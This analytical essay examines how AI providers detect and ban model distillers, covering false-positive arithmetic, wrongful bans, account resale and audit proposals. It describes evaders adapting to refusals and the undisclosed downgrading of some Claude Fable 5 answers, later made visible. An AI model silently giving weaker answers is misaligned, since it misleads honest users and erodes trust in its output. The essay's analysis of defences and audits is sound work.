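Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is good evidence of continuing demand, but papers and patents usually describe work done months earlier, so it provides little evidence about the autumn's defences.

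Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies adopted similar defences. It said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. A competitor with weaker defences can collect that money, though it may lose business later if distillers use its models to build a rival. OpenAI says it shares the signs of an attack with other providers, which should make moving harder if they act on them.

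### What happened after Twitter's mass ban

Kurt Thomas and colleagues studied an earlier market for fake accounts in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). Over ten months they followed 27 merchants and bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts. They used these to build a detector that found several million more, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of them.

Immediately after the ban, the researchers ordered about 14,000 accounts from the merchants they thought had the largest stocks, and 90 percent did not work when they arrived. Two weeks later they bought almost 7,000 more, and 54 percent did not work. At an unchanged price, and without refunds or replacements, a buyer would have paid ten times as much per working account just after the ban, but only about twice as much two weeks later.

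Twitter's ban did real damage to the merchants selling accounts, but they rebuilt much of their stock in two weeks. Bans had one advantage at Twitter that they lack with AI models, because a spammer who wanted to reach Twitter's users had to use Twitter, whereas a lab refused by Anthropic can buy answers from Google. However, AI accounts are harder to replace if the provider requires a payment card or an identity check.

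Prices can also show when a defence has stopped working. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) found that the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent as sellers exploited free internet phone numbers. The fall lasted until Google penalized the phone carriers that sellers abused most. Someone tracking only Google's bans could easily have missed this, because a seller can find a cheaper way to verify accounts without losing any.

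The University of Cambridge's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, continuously tracks the price of the text-message verification needed for a fake account on more than 500 platforms. At the launch, a verification cost about $5 on average in Japan and about 26 cents in the United States. The Cambridge researchers attributed Japan's high price partly to the country's SIM card identification rules. The index measures the price of passing one check, which is only part of the cost of keeping an AI account in use.

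### Most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate below 0.1 percent sounds low, but the reliability of an alarm also depends on how common abuse is. Let π be the share of requests that are abusive, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f].

The table applies this to 10 million requests, assuming that the classifier catches 90 percent of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Only the 0.1 percent figure comes from Anthropic, as an upper limit on false positives.

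| Abusive share | Abusive requests flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 10% |

If one request in 10,000 is abusive, about 92 percent of flags fall on honest requests. Catching every abusive request would lower that share only to 91 percent, while cutting false alarms to 0.01 percent of honest requests would lower it to 53 percent. A provider can also apply the strictest checks where abuse is most common, as Anthropic did by starting with new accounts.

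Wrongly blocking one request does limited harm, but wrongly banning the account does much more. If 0.1 percent of honest requests are falsely flagged, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm each month. A provider that banned people after a single flag would soon lose most of its busy customers.

Waiting for repeated flags works much better if false alarms are random, but they usually aren't. If they were, the chance that the same customer gets ten or more in a month would be less than one in a million, while a distiller that sends 1,000 extraction attempts would get about 900 flags. But a developer whose program regularly formats conversations in an unusual way may set off the classifier every time. An overall false alarm rate of 0.1 percent could therefore mean that most customers never see a false alarm and one in a thousand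 can't use the service at all.

A shared payment card or a common pattern of activity across accounts doesn't depend on how a developer formats requests. A provider that requires this kind of evidence as well as evidence from the conversations will ban fewer honest people, but also fewer distillers.

### Wrongly blocked, charged or banned

Anthropic charges for blocked requests only when the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If wrongly blocked requests cost about as much as others, an honest customer who spends $1,000 a month would lose less than $1 on average. But a developer whose legitimate requests repeatedly set off the classifier would lose more. Refunding customers after a successful appeal would solve this without making retries free for distillers.

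The restriction on reasoning also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through, and the API may now reject the altered conversation. Developers can let the API discard the affected reasoning, but the model then often has to repeat work, and they pay for the extra tokens. Anthropic offers other ways to make these changes and recommends discarding reasoning only as a temporary measure.

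Bans can cause greater losses. Around November 2, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Less than a week later, many users complained that they had lost their accounts. They included people who had resold free API credits, shared team subscriptions or passed on access through other software, which suggests that OpenAI was acting against resale.

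Others said they had done nothing wrong. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (杨, 每经网, 2026) reports that some Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, lost access to their accounts' saved conversations and work without warning, and that users claimed OpenAI's system had banned them because it linked them to banned accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. People who did resell access also have a reason to deny it. OpenAI's support staff directed users to the appeal process without explaining the bans, and the company published no total, so nobody outside it can estimate the error rate.

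In an earlier case, OpenAI mistakenly banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering, the study of how finished software works, and restored the account 11 days later with an apology. A small company whose product depends on the model could lose its customers in that time.

Providers could keep bans and still reduce the harm they cause. For example, they could let a suspended customer download saved work, which would be of little use to a distiller that has already stored the model's answers. They could also publish how many customers appeal and how many appeals succeed. Some wrongly banned people never appeal, so the success rate would not equal the error rate, but a sudden rise after a new detection rule would be a useful warning.

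### Silently weaker answers

A provider can also leave an account open and give it weaker answers without saying so, as the American security agencies recommended in September for suspected distillers. Anthropic had already tried a version of this for a different purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it disclosed in the model's safety document that it would silently downgrade some requests related to advanced AI development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, gives the example of a researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI model, who might unknowingly get help from a less capable model.

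This safeguard depended on the subject of the request, so it could affect an honest customer with a verified identity and one account. Anthropic said the safeguard did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work. Its stated reasons for the restriction were national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing systems.

AI researchers objected, and Anthropic ended the secrecy the next day. It kept the restriction but would now show users when a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologized.

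Open notice helps an evader, who can learn from each refusal what to change. Secret downgrading can make a distiller waste money on poor data, but it can also make an honest researcher waste weeks or publish a wrong result from a weaker model. At the base rates in the table, secretly downgrading every flagged request could mislead far more honest users than distillers.

### Measurements that would settle the question

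An outside researcher could record each week what the same transfer stations charge for the same models, and how often sellers run out of stock or close. OpenAI's device and card limits are a useful test because they began on a roughly known date. If the limits made pooled accounts more expensive, resold ChatGPT access should have become more expensive or scarcer soon afterwards. If prices and supply then recovered within weeks, the pattern would resemble what happened on Twitter.

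The researcher would also need to test the answers for substituted models and adjust the price accordingly. If a station charges 14 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens but supplies the advertised model only 70 percent of the time, the customer pays 20 cents for a dollar's worth of the real model. The researcher would learn less from prices about labs that run their own account pools or pay whatever a reseller asks.

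To measure displacement, providers would have to combine their counts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could use one definition of distillation and report monthly how many tokens they attributed to the same operators. A neutral body could then publish only the total. The Frontier Model Forum would be a natural choice because it already handles some shared evidence. If the total fell by about as much as Anthropic's own figure, displacement would be small. Meta and the cloud companies would also have to take part, and open-weight models that a lab runs on its own chips would still not be counted.

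Independent auditors could check the error rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one honest request in 1,000, an auditor would need a random sample of about 3,000 honest requests with no false alarms. The sample should come from many customers, since thousands of requests from one developer would show little about other customers.

Missed attacks are harder to find. If one request in 10,000 is abusive and the classifier catches 90 percent of them, an auditor would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one it missed. Planting test accounts would take much less work. The auditor could run small extraction campaigns with the provider's consent, keep the details from its detection staff, and record how much data the accounts collected before the provider stopped them. The auditor could then repeat the test with new accounts to measure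 how much a ban slows down an operator who comes back.
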